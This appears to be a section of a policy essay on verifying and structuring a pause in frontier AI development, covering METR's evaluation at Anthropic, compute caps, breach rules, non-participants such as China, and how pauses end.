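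METR's early work at Anthropic shows the limits of outside review. Its team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR did not have unrestricted access.

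Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic names information about computing and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but a rival would need that information to confirm that a training run had not started. The rival would have to take METR's word, much as the Soviet Union would have had to trust inspectors not to be spies.

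Still, METR has been willing to contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR disclosed), and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's power to withdraw that authority is the most serious objection, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A law could fix this, and Amodei's November essay proposes one that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what evaluators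 may see or how they should report it, nor a settled way to pay for them.

Even excellent evaluators know only about the company they work in. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of six developers is secretly training above an agreed limit, and has no reason to suspect one more than another. Evaluators work at two of the six and would catch 90 per cent of violations there. If one of the six is cheating, the evaluators have only a 30 per cent chance of catching it, so a clean report from both companies lowers the observer's estimate to about 7 per cent. With evaluators at all six, clean reports would lower it to about 1 per cent. The 7 per cent figure may be too low, because a company that plans to cheat will probably be slow to let evaluators in. Evaluators in San Francisco would also learn almost nothing about a laboratory in China or a secret government project.

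### What continues during a pause

Even if the evaluators confirm that the six-week delay was real, it may have slowed Anthropic very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that delaying pretraining by six weeks pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

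That estimate covers only the delay. Starting in April, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It gave some pretraining researchers security tasks too. People securing the company's systems are not improving its models, so moving them could slow the company more than the late start does.

A waiting period slows research directly, because it temporarily keeps the newest model out of the work on its successor. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects a wait of that length to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures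 are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on how much the forecasters assume AI speeds up its own development.

Developers can also use a pause to buy chips. The run described in the section on hidden training needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so a developer that starts immediately finishes on day 90. If it instead waits six weeks and doubles its chips during that time, the run takes 45 days and ends on day 87. The pause therefore causes no delay, provided the larger number of chips works as efficiently. The developer can also collect data during the pause by having permitted models attempt problems and saving the best answers for later training. The Soviet Union likewise had a large series of tests ready when it left the moratorium in 1961.

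Banning such preparations would be difficult, because a company with a growing number of users has a good reason to buy chips. A cap on how much computing each developer may use for research and training in any quarter would work better. Extra chips would then bring little advantage when large runs resumed, as long as the cap stayed in place. Lifland favours such caps over holding back models until safety measures catch up. A cap would also cover the small experiments that a ban on large runs would allow. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving users on the same chips, and a cap cannot stop someone from thinking of a better method.

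### What counts as a breach

The companies made their 2026 promises to the public, not to one another, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can accuse the other of breaking an agreement. An agreement between them, or between governments, would need to define what it forbids. The 1958 declarations didn't do this, so the American government could decide in secret that its tiny hydronuclear experiments were not nuclear tests.

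Current AI promises leave similar loopholes. A company that has delayed pretraining can still do a lot of reinforcement learning on an existing model. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make five modest improvements instead of a single large one and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every small improvement, which he acknowledges is generous.

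Capability measurements are also open to dispute. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's data, METR could conclude only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Two rival governments with less data and less goodwill would find it much harder to agree. A limit in FLOP is a worse guide to danger, but it leaves less room for dispute.

Even with a clear rule, the evidence of a breach will often be ambiguous. In the example in the first section, only 23 per cent of alarms came from real violations. If any alarm let the other parties resume training, most such pauses would end because of a false alarm. The agreement could instead require the accused party to explain itself within a fixed time by opening a site or its records. Suppose this second check clears 95 per cent of innocent parties and catches 80 per cent of guilty ones. The chance of a violation then falls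 from 23 per cent to about 6 per cent for a party that passes and rises to about 83 per cent for one that fails.

A party that has not cheated might still refuse the second check to protect military secrets, so treating refusal as a breach will sometimes punish an innocent party. But if refusing carries no penalty, a guilty party will always refuse.

Favaro and Clark say a credible pause must also specify who decides whether a participant has cheated. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, includes a version in which one auditor tests every participant's models and all participants pause if any model fails. This stops companies from judging themselves and gives each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But it also gives them all a reason to hope the auditor finds nothing, the same kind of incentive that kept the biologists at UCSF quiet in 1977.

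Not every breach should end the pause. Eisenhower kept the moratorium going after the Soviet tests of November 1958, and it lasted almost three more years. A cap on computing would make a milder penalty easy to design, because a developer that exceeded its limit in one quarter could have the excess, or twice the excess, deducted from its limit for the next.

### Those who stay outside

The 1958 declarations also had no rule for countries that had not promised to stop testing, so the French tests gave the Soviet Union a grievance with no way to settle it. An AI agreement would face the same problem with any American company that refused to join, and above all with China.

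A US law could bind everyone in the country. The government can already act quickly against a finished model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model because of officials' concerns. Stopping a release is easier than stopping research, though, because users notice at once when a model disappears. The AI Futures Project's Plan A put international coordination first, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American rules may be better.

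Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), offered a simpler rule: the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard thought this would by definition keep the frontier from advancing, but the frontier would move if a second company used the model to overtake the first. Howard does not want a slowdown and meant the idea as a challenge to those who do.

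If China keeps developing AI, the useful length of an American pause depends on how far ahead the United States is. Amodei says leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped and Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, a lead of that size would be gone in 6 to 12 months. If the Americans worked at half speed, it would last 12 to 24 months. Chinese progress might slow down without new American models to learn from, or speed up if somebody stole the weights of one.

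An agreement could state in advance how much an outsider may do before the parties may respond. They might, for example, be allowed to speed up once an outsider's best model came within three months of their own on agreed tests. If the parties started nine months ahead and stopped completely, the outsider would reach that point after six months. Such a rule would let people check whether an outsider's progress justified speeding up or was just a convenient excuse. It would work well for models that anyone can download or rent, but not for one that a government kept secret, because people would argue about what the outsider could have built, as Teller did about Soviet tests.

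### Whether to pause at all

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does want some agreements with China. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by common testing before release, and then a speed limit on self-improvement.

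The AI Futures Project wants the reverse order. Lifland explains that it would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing the race.

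Amodei and Lifland disagree about China partly because they disagree about how long safety work will take. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The United States might gain that much time without any promise from China, by working at half speed until its lead is gone. Lifland thinks the work will take many years. If he is right, the lead is far too short, and only an agreement that includes China could provide enough time.

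It is less clear that pausing first would persuade China to negotiate. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 was at most one reason the United States and Britain stopped their own tests seven months later.

Other critics doubt that the companies mean it. Anthropic published its June essay days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected hype, and that the Trump adviser David Sacks had earlier accused the company of seeking self-serving regulation. An article from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted the same timing, which suggests that some Chinese readers would see an American offer to slow down as a commercial move. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so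 encourages others to race. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a commentary that supported the June warning but argued that Anthropic had understated the barriers to controlling the technology.

Competition gives companies a reason to keep going even if they sincerely want to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders who increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but would lose too much by slowing down alone. Verification is meant to solve that problem, so doubts about the companies' motives are a reason to want more verification.

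Verification would have to improve as the stakes rose. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought Amodei would not fake a pause now, because he would lose people's trust for little gain, but might be tempted if superintelligence were only a few months away. Iklé's argument about deterrence also implies that cheating becomes harder to deter as the gain from it grows. If monitors catch half of all violations, a penalty as large as the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the gain grows tenfold and the penalty stays the same, monitors have to catch about 91 per cent.

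Amodei's position also makes the June offer harder to rely on. Anthropic had said it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. Good verification would address the objection that a pause is infeasible, and would partly address his fear of authoritarian states, since they would have stopped too. But he also thinks a pause would sacrifice benefits, and verification would not prevent that loss.

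### How a pause would end

A fixed date is the simplest ending, and OpenAI used one for its two-week pause. Everyone knows when such a pause will end, but it ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Developers also know exactly when to have their chips and data ready.

A pause can instead last until a condition is met. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The text, which the AI Safety Newsletter reprinted, names nobody to judge either condition. The organisers of the 2015 summit on genome editing made the same omission, which left that judgement to He Jiankui. Anthropic set narrower conditions, requiring each team it moved to security work to meet certain security criteria before going back. Such criteria are easier to apply,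 but Anthropic both wrote them and decided when a team had met them.

A slowdown can also end when permanent rules replace it, as the containment rules agreed at Asilomar did after seven months. Amodei's proposed law, with its risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators and waiting periods, could do the same. The biologists started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence of safety came in, whereas Amodei would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it substantially. If the danger grows as quickly as he fears, the agency would have to recognise it and act within months, against companies with a lot of money at stake. Starting with a long wait and shortening it would put the burden of proof on the companies.

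A party may want to leave a pause, so the agreement needs a period of notice. The Soviet Union gave about a day's notice before resuming nuclear tests in 1961, and the United States needed until the following spring to begin a full series of atmospheric tests. AI developers could restart much faster, because their data centres would have been running permitted work during the pause. If notice released every party on the same day, the party that gave it could gain a head start only by preparing in secret. But that party would also have little reason to comply, since the agreement was about to end. Inspectors and evaluators would therefore be most useful during the notice period, and the agreement should oblige every party to keep them until that period ends.

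Anthropic has not promised to give notice when its own delay ends. It will begin pretraining its next model in January, or later if it decides it needs more time, and outsiders will know that pretraining has begun only if Anthropic or its evaluators tell them.
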